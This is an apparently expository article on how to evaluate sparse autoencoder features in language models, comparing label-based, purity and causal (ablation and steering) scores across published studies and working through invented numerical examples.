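The second test was an intervention. The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but some of its neurons get the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Huang and colleagues built two such tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so they compared groups of neurons, chosen in three ways:

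- Neurons whose explanations named the concept did about as well as random neurons on most tasks. Numbers were the exception.
- Random neurons served as the baseline.
- Neurons whose firing tracked the concept in the test sentences did far better. In the first layer, the 20% with the closest match accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

So firing patterns did predict causal effects in this experiment. The explanations did not, probably in part because they described the firing patterns badly.

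### Logical and statistical independence

Two tests are *logically* independent if passing or failing one never guarantees a particular result on the other. They are *statistically* independent if the result of one doesn't even change the odds for the other. Here are 1,000 invented features:

| | Model uses the feature | Model does not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label predicts firing | 300 | 200 | 500 |
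| Label does not predict firing | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The model uses some well-labeled features and not others, and the same is true of the rest, so neither result implies the other. But the model uses 60% of the well-labeled features and only 20% of the rest, a correlation of 0.41. If the tests were statistically independent, both shares would be 40%.

The claim that label quality and causal use are statistically independent is stronger than the claim that a good label doesn't guarantee use. If good labels did guarantee use, the two would be positively correlated, unless the model used every feature. A single well-labeled feature that the model doesn't use disproves the guarantee, but it is almost no evidence about the correlation.

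In principle, whether a feature fires is logically independent of whether the model uses it. Firing depends only on the layers below the SAE, so replacing all the later layers could completely change the effects of ablation while leaving every label score the same.

Guo and colleagues prove the stronger result that a model's activations and outputs on natural prompts don't determine the effect of steering. Suppose a model's activations have the form (a, 0) on every natural prompt, and its output is a. A second model has the same activations on those prompts, but its output is a + 5b for any activations (a, b). Any statistic computed from activations and outputs on natural prompts is then the same for both models. But steering along (0.6, 0.8) raises the first model's output by 0.6 and the second's by 4.6. Replacing the 5 with another number could give the second model any steering effect,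 including a negative one.

The proof applies whenever an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which they don't vary across the prompts. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay in such directions, partly because they analysed at most eleven prompts at a time. The activations would vary in more directions with more prompts. The proof limits only what a tester can learn from firing data, and a tester who has the model can also intervene on it.

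*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that the feature for a token can have a clear causal role in one family of SAEs and be redundant in another. Both features are equally easy to interpret, so having a clear meaning doesn't determine whether ablating a feature matters.

### Four FADE scores for the same label

The FADE framework of Puri and colleagues scores each label on clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. The first three concern firing, and purity is the average precision described earlier.

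*Clarity* measures whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature. A language model writes the texts, and the tester compares the feature's activation on them with its activation on random natural texts. The score is

|2P − 1|,

where P is the share of pairs, each with one written and one natural text, in which the written text has the higher activation. Suppose a feature fires on 60% of the written texts and almost never on random ones. If ties count as half, P is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8, and clarity is 0.6. For a rarely firing feature, clarity is therefore roughly the share of written texts that activate it. (The formula printed in the paper counts a tie as a loss. A feature that never fired would then have P = 0 and a perfect clarity of 1, so anyone who reimplements the score should check how it handles ties.)

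*Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural texts. The tester takes 50 texts with very strong activations and 450 from the rest of the range. A language model rates whether each text expresses the labeled concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the tester drops the partial matches. P is the share of pairs in which a text that clearly expresses the concept has a higher activation than one that doesn't express it.

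*Faithfulness* is a steering score. The model continues 50 natural texts by 30 tokens each, with the feature set to −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50 times its highest recorded activation. A language model judges which continuations express the concept. If R is the list of shares that do, one for each setting, and R₀ is the share with the feature at zero, then

faithfulness = max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀).

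If 1 of the 50 continuations expresses the concept at the zero setting and 10 do at the best setting, faithfulness is (0.20 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.18. A feature with no effect can score above zero because the formula uses the highest of seven noisy shares. If each continuation has a 4% chance of expressing the concept at every setting, the expected score is about 0.04.

Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. They compared their own labels with those on Neuronpedia and also scored the model's neurons.

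| Labels and units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own labels, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Own labels, SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia labels, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia labels, SAE with 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Own labels, neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

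For the smaller SAE, better labels raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69, but left faithfulness at 0.17. The larger SAE scored lower on every measure. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features represent narrower concepts, which are harder to put into words. The gap in faithfulness between SAE features and neurons is hard to interpret, because the test multiplies a neuron's current activation, which may be tiny, but an SAE feature's maximum activation.

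### Why the firing scores come apart

One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". The label has low clarity because a model asked to write about belts produces texts about trousers and car seats, and the feature doesn't fire on them. Responsiveness and purity are still high because the texts with the strongest activations contain the word "belt", and few of the other natural texts mention an ordinary belt that could count against the label.

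Another feature fires strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated common words, which lowers its clarity and purity. Purity is much more sensitive than responsiveness to this unrelated firing. Suppose 20 of 500 texts contain "each", and the feature fires on them with strengths of 4 to 6. It also fires on 24 unrelated texts with strengths above 8, and on nothing else. A text with "each" still ranks above 456 of the 480 others, so P is 0.95 and responsiveness is 0.90. But the 24 unrelated texts rank highest, so purity is only 0.28.

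A high simulation score does not guarantee high purity. Puri and colleagues took published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the 10% with the highest simulation scores. Clarity and responsiveness were barely higher than for the whole sample, and purity was lower. They point out that the model that wrote these labels had been fine-tuned on descriptions with high simulation scores. Such training favours labels that name a trigger for strong activations, even if they leave out the neuron's other triggers.

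One of these labels was about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". Its simulation score was 0.77, but its purity was close to zero because the neuron also fires on some uses of "is" and some code patterns. A label about the word "is" had lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity. The neuron is polysemantic, so no label that names only one of these triggers can do well on all three scores.

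### What a low faithfulness score can mean

Puri and colleagues also tried two other kinds of label. One lists the ten vocabulary words that the feature's decoder direction promotes most, and the other lists words that are unusually common in the texts where the feature fires.

| Label for the SAE with 16,000 features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
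| Neuronpedia labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Words common in the firing texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Words promoted by the decoder | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

(The paper gives faithfulness as 0.21 here and 0.17 in the earlier comparison, for what appear to be the same labels and SAE.)

Labels made from promoted words have the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity. This is expected because steering promotes exactly the words on the list, but the list doesn't show what makes the feature fire. The input and output scores discussed under steering show the same split between what makes a feature fire and how it affects the output.

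Faithfulness depends on the label as well as the feature. When Puri and colleagues changed only the language model that wrote the labels, average faithfulness ranged from 0.10 with a very small model to 0.19 with a large one. A feature can strongly affect the output and still score zero if its label names something other than that effect.

The score can also miss features that suppress a concept, because the formula ignores falls in the share of continuations containing it. Even if the formula counted falls, a feature that entirely removed a concept found in 2% of continuations would lower the share by only two points. The negative settings may catch some of these features, but Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is poorly suited to them. Since the other settings go up to 50 times the feature's maximum, even a high score doesn't show that the model uses the feature on ordinary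 text.

FADE's averages can't show how strongly firing and steering scores are correlated either. To save computation, Puri and colleagues measured faithfulness only for features that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. This excluded any feature with a strong effect but a label that predicted its firing badly. If the averages cover only the features tested for faithfulness, the 0.29 for promoted words may also come from an easier group of features, those that fire on the same words they promote.

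### Ninety SAEs compared

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared whole SAEs. They trained 90, covering three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE's interpretability score was the average detection score of 100 feature labels, and its steering score was the average AxBench score for the same 100 features.

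Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

A third factor may explain part of this correlation. SAEs that reconstructed more of the variance tended to score lower on both interpretability (τ = −0.41) and steering (τ = −0.20). Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation between interpretability and steering was only 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

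Wang and colleagues then selected features that steer strongly. They amplified each feature on the prompt "From my experience," and measured the change in the log-probability of the model's top next token. They kept the features with the largest changes in either direction and tried several cutoffs for each SAE. The average steering score more than doubled in all three models, but the correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

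The paper concludes that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering features. The evidence for this is weak, because the paper recomputed only the steering score for those features and left the interpretability score as the average over all 100. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the best steering features have good labels.

Selection alone can also weaken a correlation. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5, and a researcher keeps only the top tenth on one of them, the correlation in that group is about 0.23 because the remaining scores vary less, even though the underlying relationship is the same. Wang and colleagues selected features within each SAE and kept all 90 SAEs, so this figure does not apply directly to their study. Still, keeping only the few best features from each SAE removes much of the information about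 how its typical features steer.

The earlier preprint by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, gives a value of −0.07 after selection, but this is for the *percentage* improvement in steering, which is a different quantity. SAEs with better labels tended to start with higher steering scores, which makes a large percentage improvement harder to achieve.

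### From SAEs to single features

A correlation between SAEs is not a correlation between features. Take two SAEs with two features each:

| | Label score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE A, first feature | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| SAE A, second feature | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| SAE B, first feature | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| SAE B, second feature | 0.6 | 0.3 |

SAE A has the higher average on both scores, so the scores agree about which SAE is better. But within each SAE, the feature with the better label steers worse. A τ of 0.30 between SAEs could help someone choose an SAE, but it doesn't help them choose a feature.

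Wang and colleagues plotted each feature's label score and steering score, and found features with good labels at every level of steering. They conclude that the two scores are nearly unrelated, but don't report a correlation. They also tried steering with only the 10% of features with the best label scores. Compared with using all the features, the average steering score fell by 35% for Gemma 2 2B and 19% for Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 10% for Qwen2.5 3B.

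Some of this disagreement may come from the labels. One of the paper's examples of a feature that steers well but is hard to interpret is labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". It scored 0.57 for interpretability and 1.32 out of 2 for steering. Nearly any sentence describes an action or a process, so the judge would find the concept in almost any steered text. A vague label predicts firing poorly but is easy to satisfy by steering, so it lowers the correlation between the two scores regardless of what the feature does.

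Precise labels can lead to the opposite error. A feature labeled as terms about differentiation in mathematics scored perfectly on interpretability and zero on steering. When Wang and colleagues steered it on the prompt "I heard that", the model wrote about "Math and Science". The feature evidently affects the output, though not in the way its label suggests.

Other studies compare different pairs of scores on single features:

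| Scores compared | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Label score and sensitivity | One SAE for Gemma 2 2B | 0.24 |
| Fuzzing score and intervention score | SAE features in Gemma 2 9B | Slightly negative |
| Selectivity and effect of ablation | Ten name features in GPT-2 Small | −0.56 |
| Match to a known concept and specificity of ablation | 22 concepts in a toy model, two SAEs | 0.66 |

The two strongest correlations are the least reliable. The −0.56 comes from only ten features in *From Correlation to Cause*, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.1. The 0.66 comes from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, which pooled a good SAE with a bad one. In the good SAE, ablating the matched feature typically moved its target about 169 times as much as everything else, while in the bad one the typical ratio was zero. That difference could produce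 most of the correlation even if the scores were unrelated within each SAE.

The direction of one feature in the bad SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with a known concept, which counts as a match. But the feature never fired when that concept appeared alone, so ablating it had no effect.

Larger samples give better evidence against statistical independence. Zhang and Wang, for example, found a small but statistically clear gap in label scores between dominant features and the rest. As they note, causal use depends on what later layers do with a feature, not only on its share of the activation. But in the truth experiment with Gemma 2 9B, the features best aligned with a probe and the features the output was most sensitive to overlapped far more than they would if information and influence were independent.

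A weak correlation between two scores may also reflect measurement noise rather than independence. The expected correlation between two noisy scores is their true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores' reliabilities. Detection scores on Pythia-160M had a reliability of only 0.18 across different samples of passages. If a causal score had a reliability of 0.5 and its true correlation with the detection score were 0.6, scoring each feature once would give an expected correlation of about 0.6 × √(0.18 × 0.5) = 0.18.

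## Reading the three results together and deciding what to do

The three scores are at best weakly correlated, so a tester needs all of them for each feature, plus a way to turn them into a decision. Aquin, a company that sells interpretability software, published a method for doing this in 2026. It describes the three properties as orthogonal and recommends reading the scores as a "diagnostic triple" instead of adding them up. The idea is sound, but the scores have weaknesses, as a worked example shows.

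### Aquin's three scores

- **InterpScore** tests the label. The tester takes ten sentences on which the feature should fire according to its label and ten on which it should not, and records the feature's highest activation in each. The score is Cohen's d, the standardized difference between the two averages. Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.
- **FeaturePurityScore** tests monosemanticity. It is the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings of the sentences on which the feature fired above a threshold.
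- **Model Utilization Index (MUI)** tests causal use. The tester ablates the feature at each token where it fires, computes the KL divergence of the next-token prediction there, averages over these tokens and divides by the entropy of the original prediction.

*Model Utility Law* (Cao, Ying and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Model Utilization Index" for a different measure, the share of a model's neurons or features that are active during a task. That index describes a whole model and involves no ablation, so the two can't be compared.

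### One invented feature

Suppose a feature fires only on warnings about peanuts, but its label is "food allergy warnings". All numbers in this example are invented.

| Sentences | Highest activation in each |
|---|---|
| Ten that fit the label | 8, 6, 6, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ten that do not | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The averages are 2.4 and 0, and the pooled standard deviation is 2.29, so d is 1.05. The InterpScore is therefore a perfect 1, although the feature did not fire on six of the ten sentences that fit its label.

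One reason is that d = 1 is a low bar. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes a more intuitive way to read d, as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. For two normal distributions with the same spread, this chance is

Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 1 it is 76%, so even in the ideal case about a quarter of the comparisons go the wrong way.

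SAE activations are far from normally distributed, because most of them are exactly zero. For the peanut feature, a fitting sentence has the higher activation in 40 of the 100 pairs and the other 60 are ties, so the score depends heavily on how ties are counted. The version of this statistic in *Not normal*, a simulation study of skewed data, leaves ties out, which would give 100%. Counting each tie as half, as the AUROC does, gives 70%. The plain count, that the feature fires on four out of ten fitting sentences, is more informative than any of these figures.

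With ten sentences on each side, d is also very imprecise. For groups of n sentences each, its standard error is roughly

√(2/n + d²/(4n)),

which is 0.47 for n = 10 and d = 1. A measured d of 1 is thus compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.9. A standard error of 0.1 would take about 225 sentences on each side. Cutting off negative values adds a bias, since a label with no predictive value at all would score about 0.18 on average instead of 0.

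Suppose the purity score, the average similarity between the four sentences on which the feature fired, is 0.70. That average rests on only six pairs. If the four sentences come from the ten that the tester wrote to fit the label, they were bound to resemble each other, and the score can't reveal a second meaning that the label leaves out. The firing sentences should instead come from a sample of ordinary text. Even then, an average can hide a less common meaning, and 0.70 means little until the tester knows how similar unrelated sentences are in the same embedding model.

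For the MUI, suppose that the feature fires on one token in each of the four sentences:

| Token | KL divergence (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2.00 |
| Average | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.52 |

At token 4, the model gave one next token a probability of 98%, and ablation lowered this to about 76%. Dividing the average KL divergence by the average entropy gives an MUI of 0.05, but averaging the four per-token ratios gives 0.52. Aquin's description fits either calculation. The first result makes the feature look nearly irrelevant, while the second depends almost entirely on the confident prediction at token 4.

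Aquin describes the MUI as a score between 0 and 1, but KL divergence can be much larger than entropy. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and ablation swaps them, the KL divergence is 4.50 nats and the entropy is 0.056, for a ratio of about 80. The score therefore needs a cap at 1. Capping the ratio for each token in the example lowers the average from 0.52 to 0.27, a third possible answer. Reporting the KL divergence in nats is simpler, next to the values for control features that fire as often and as strongly.

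Aquin measures the change from ablating a feature only at the token where the feature fires, but many features, such as those in Elimadi's name task, affect the prediction several tokens later. Aquin also describes zeroing the feature's "projection onto the residual stream", which could mean subtracting what the feature adds or removing everything along its decoder direction. For the activation vector (3, 1) from the earlier examples, with a feature that adds 2 units along (0.8, 0.6), the second method removes 3 units, one of which the feature did not add. The licence of Aquin Labs' *Aquin SDK* forbids reverse engineering, so an outside tester can't use the code to find out which method Aquin uses.

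The peanut feature's label is too broad and its effect on later tokens is unknown, although with scores of 1, 0.70 and 0.05 the feature looks well labeled, monosemantic and almost unused.

### The eight patterns

To read the results as passes and failures, the tester needs cutoffs and should set them before looking at the results. Aquin's post describes scores as high or low but doesn't give cutoffs. The best cutoffs come from controls, such as shuffled labels for the first test and matched features for ablation.

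| Label predicts firing | One concept | Model uses it | Likely cause | Next test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The feature matches its label | Harder silent passages and a second corpus | Keep it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model doesn't use the information, or other features do the same job | Ablate it together with near-duplicates and measure later tokens | Keep it for detection only |
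| Yes | No | Yes | The label lists several meanings, or the feature fires on one word in unrelated contexts | Look at the firing tokens and cluster the firing texts | Split it, unless one word explains every firing |
| Yes | No | No | The label lists several meanings, none with a measurable effect | Cluster the firing texts and ablate within each cluster | Split it and keep the parts for detection only |
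| No | Yes | Yes | The label is wrong, too broad or too narrow | Write a new label and score it on fresh passages | Relabel it |
| No | Yes | No | The label is wrong, and the feature is unused or replaceable | Test a new label, then ablate near-duplicates together | Relabel it and keep it for detection only |
| No | No | Yes | The feature has several meanings that the label doesn't cover | Cluster the firing texts, then label and ablate each cluster | Split it and relabel the parts |
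| No | No | No | The firing has no clear pattern, or there are too few firing passages | Count the firing passages and repeat all three tests | Discard it if it fails again |

The tests will put many features in the wrong row. If each test gives the right verdict 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three verdicts are right for only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of features. The tester should repeat any test whose score is close to its cutoff before acting on the result.

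**Relabeling** takes the least work. Aquin calls a bad label on an otherwise good feature the most actionable pattern and writes that a second labeling pass with real firing examples typically fixes it, but gives no success rate. A new label won't help much if absorption has left arbitrary gaps in when the feature fires. If two or three new labels fail, a short list of typical firing passages is more useful than another label.

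**Splitting** usually leaves the SAE unchanged, because dividing the feature itself would mean retraining. The tester sorts the firing texts into groups, labels each group and treats the feature as a separate detector in each. A larger SAE for the same model may already have a separate feature for each group. The tester should ablate the feature within each group, because the model may use only one of the meanings. An average change of 0.1 nats in the output, for example, could come from a change of 0.2 in knitting patterns and none in tax guides.

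**Detection only** means the feature is good evidence of what is in a text, but not of why the model answers as it does. The verdict applies to one SAE, since a token's feature can matter in one family of SAEs and be redundant in another, even on the same base model. According to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, the activation function alone doesn't explain this difference, which leaves the rest of the training method as the most likely cause. Failing the ablation test is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the *concept*.

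**Discarding** a feature means leaving it out of the analysis, not deleting it from the SAE, which would increase the reconstruction error. Aquin calls a feature that scores low on everything "dead", but researchers normally use that word for a feature that never fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, for example, describes how features in a Top-k SAE "die" when their activations are no longer among the k largest and they stop receiving a training signal.

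A dead feature in this sense has no scores. Its activations are all zero, so Cohen's d is 0 divided by 0, and there are no firing sentences to compare and no tokens at which to ablate it. Software that stores these missing values as zeros makes a dead feature look like one that failed all three tests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* avoids this by reporting every causal score with the *fired fraction*, which is the share of concept-containing texts on which the feature fires. Even in the paper's well-trained toy SAE, 2 of 22 features matched a concept almost perfectly (cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998) but never fired on it in 500 samples.

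### Why averaging the scores is a mistake

Here are three invented features with the same average score:

| | Label predictiveness | Monosemanticity | Causal use | Average | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | Keep for detection only |
| Feature B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.65 | Relabel |
| Feature C | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | Split |

What to do depends on which of the three scores are low, and averaging them hides this. Averaging also lets a high score on one question make up for a failure on another, even though the model may not use a feature whose label is very accurate.

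Real scores are also on different scales. Liu and Deng's median KL divergences were as low as 0.02 nats for features linked to recognisable output tokens and 0.0001 nats for others. With an entropy of 2 nats, the MUI would be 0.01 for the first group and 0.00005 for the second. The first effect is 200 times as large, but it raises the average of the three scores by only about 0.003. A difference of 0.01 in purity, which could easily be noise, would change the average as much. In practice, ranking features by the average would therefore mean ranking them by label and purity.

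### How many features pass all three tests

Pass rates for separate tests can give too good an impression. Suppose that 70% of features pass each test. If the same features pass every time, 70% pass all three. If no feature fails more than one test, the three groups of failures don't overlap, they add up to 90%, and only 10% pass everything. In general, for pass rates a, b and c,

max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ share passing all three ≤ min(a, b, c).

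If 70% of features pass each test and the tests are statistically independent, 0.7³, or 34%, pass all three. If each pair of pass/fail results instead has a correlation of 0.2, 53% of features pass any given pair of tests, and between 36% and 50% pass all three.

A paper that reports a 70% pass rate on each of the three tests has not shown that most of its features are trustworthy. It should give the share that passes all three, and preferably the number of features in each of the eight pass/fail patterns.

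### Which use needs which test

Few uses need a feature to pass everything.

| Use | What the feature needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Searching data | Precision on ordinary text | Causal use |
| Monitoring a model | High sensitivity and few false alarms on the texts the model will see | Usually causal use |
| Steering | The intended effect at the planned strength, with tolerable side effects | A label that predicts firing |
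| Explaining a computation | All three properties, on the texts in question | An effect under strong steering |

**Searching data** is the least demanding use. If a researcher wants fifty examples of allergy warnings, a feature with 30% precision is good enough, since someone can read 170 hits and discard the false ones. A second meaning is only a minor problem if it is easy to filter out. Sensitivity matters only if the search has to be complete. The peanut feature would be a poor way to estimate how many allergy warnings a corpus contains, because it would miss every warning about milk.

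**Monitoring** is harder because nobody sees the cases that the feature misses. A detection score gives little information about these misses, so the tester needs the sensitivity measure of Tian and colleagues or a set of known cases. Combining features can help, since two features that each independently catch half of the cases catch three quarters together. But false alarms add up too. A false alarm rate of 0.1% on a million messages a day means 1,000 false alarms a day, however few real cases there are.

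The test texts also have to resemble the texts in deployment. The interpretability company Goodfire faced this problem when it built detectors of personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten. The detectors had to work on production data, but they were trained on synthetic data to avoid using real users' information. Goodfire compared how well probes on SAE features and other kinds of probe handled this change. This is the right comparison for any monitor, because an ordinary probe might do the same job without an SAE.

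You can use a feature to monitor topics in a text even if the model doesn't use it. Whether the model uses the feature matters more if the aim is to predict what the model will do, because a feature could fire whenever a statement is false without influencing whether the model repeats the statement.

**Steering** depends on what changing the feature does to the output, and its firing can be irrelevant. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* gives an extreme example from a toy model that stored some concepts as pairs in opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each pair, which fired for the first concept and never for the second. The feature was therefore useless for detecting the second concept, and ablating it when that concept was present had no effect. But pushing the feature to a negative value produced the second concept in the output. In five such cases, the effect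 on the intended concept was 143 to 310 times as large as the average effect on everything else.

Real language models are messier, but the same advice applies. Someone who needs a feature for steering should select it by its measured effect, as Wang and colleagues did, and write a label that describes that effect. A wrong firing label does no harm as long as nobody uses it for something else.

**Explaining a computation** is the most demanding use, because the claim is that the model relies on this feature for this task. Passing an ablation test only partly supports that claim. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features sets out nine experiments, which apply three interventions (ablating the feature, raising it and ablating a neighbouring feature) to three kinds of task (the feature's own, a related one and an unrelated one). By its count, even the best-studied features have results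 for only two of the nine, both on the feature's own task.

For a feature about peanut warnings, the ablation part of the grid might look like this, with invented KL divergences in nats:

| | Peanut warnings | Other food warnings | Train timetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the feature | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Ablate a neighbouring feature | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

These results would support the explanation, because each feature mainly affects its own texts. If all four numbers for food warnings were around 0.15, the features might still matter, but the claim that one of them handles peanuts would have no support. The tester should measure these effects where the features fire, since a feature that doesn't fire on timetables automatically scores zero there.

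An explanation should also hold under a different SAE. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so they don't by themselves show which mechanism the model uses. If a second SAE divides the same computation into quite different features, an explanation that names one feature as *the* responsible component is too specific.

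### Testing in order of cost

1. **Count the firings.** One run of the model and the SAE over a large corpus gives every feature's firing rate, its strengths and its firing passages. Features with too few passages should go on a separate list of untested features.
2. **Compare the firing texts.** Listing the firing tokens needs no further model, and embedding the texts needs only a small one.
3. **Write and score the label.** The explainer and the scorer are large language models, so this is the first step with a noticeable price per feature.
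4. **Test sensitivity, and find the odd one out.** Both need more work from a language model. They are worth doing for features that someone intends to use.
5. **Ablate.** Gradient-based estimates can produce a shortlist, and real ablations with matched controls then confirm it.
6. **Steer.** This needs a search over strengths, newly written text at every strength and a judge to read it.

Labeling features costs much less than scoring them. EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the prices Paulo and colleagues gave for detection and fuzzing, scoring the same number of features would cost about $19,000, nearly 15 times as much as labeling them with Llama. Prices change, but the gap is a reason to label every feature but score only a random sample and the features that matter.

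Most of the model runs in an ablation test go to the controls. With 100 texts and 20 controls, one feature needs 2,100 altered runs. A tester who ablates many features on similar texts can use them as controls for each other, which cuts this to about 100 runs per feature. Steering one feature at eight strengths on 50 prompts, with 30 new tokens per output, takes 12,000 generated tokens and 400 verdicts from the judge.

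The cheapest test should not always come first. If the tests are independent and a feature has to pass all of them, the total cost is lowest when they run in order of

cost of the test / share of features it rejects.

Suppose a label test takes 1 unit of work per feature and rejects 30% of features, while ablation takes 10 units and rejects 80%. Dividing the work by the fraction rejected gives 3.3 for the label test and 12.5 for ablation, so the label test should go first. The average is then 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 units per feature, compared with 10.2 if ablation goes first. If shared controls reduce ablation to 2 units, its ratio falls to 2.5 and it should go first, for an average of 2.2 units instead of 2.4.

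This rule treats every failure as final, but a feature that fails only because of a bad label needs a new label. A tester who drops it may lose one of the most useful features in the SAE. Stopping at the first failure also suits only someone who is choosing features to use. To find out how many features fall into each of the eight patterns, a tester has to run all three tests on every feature in the same random sample.
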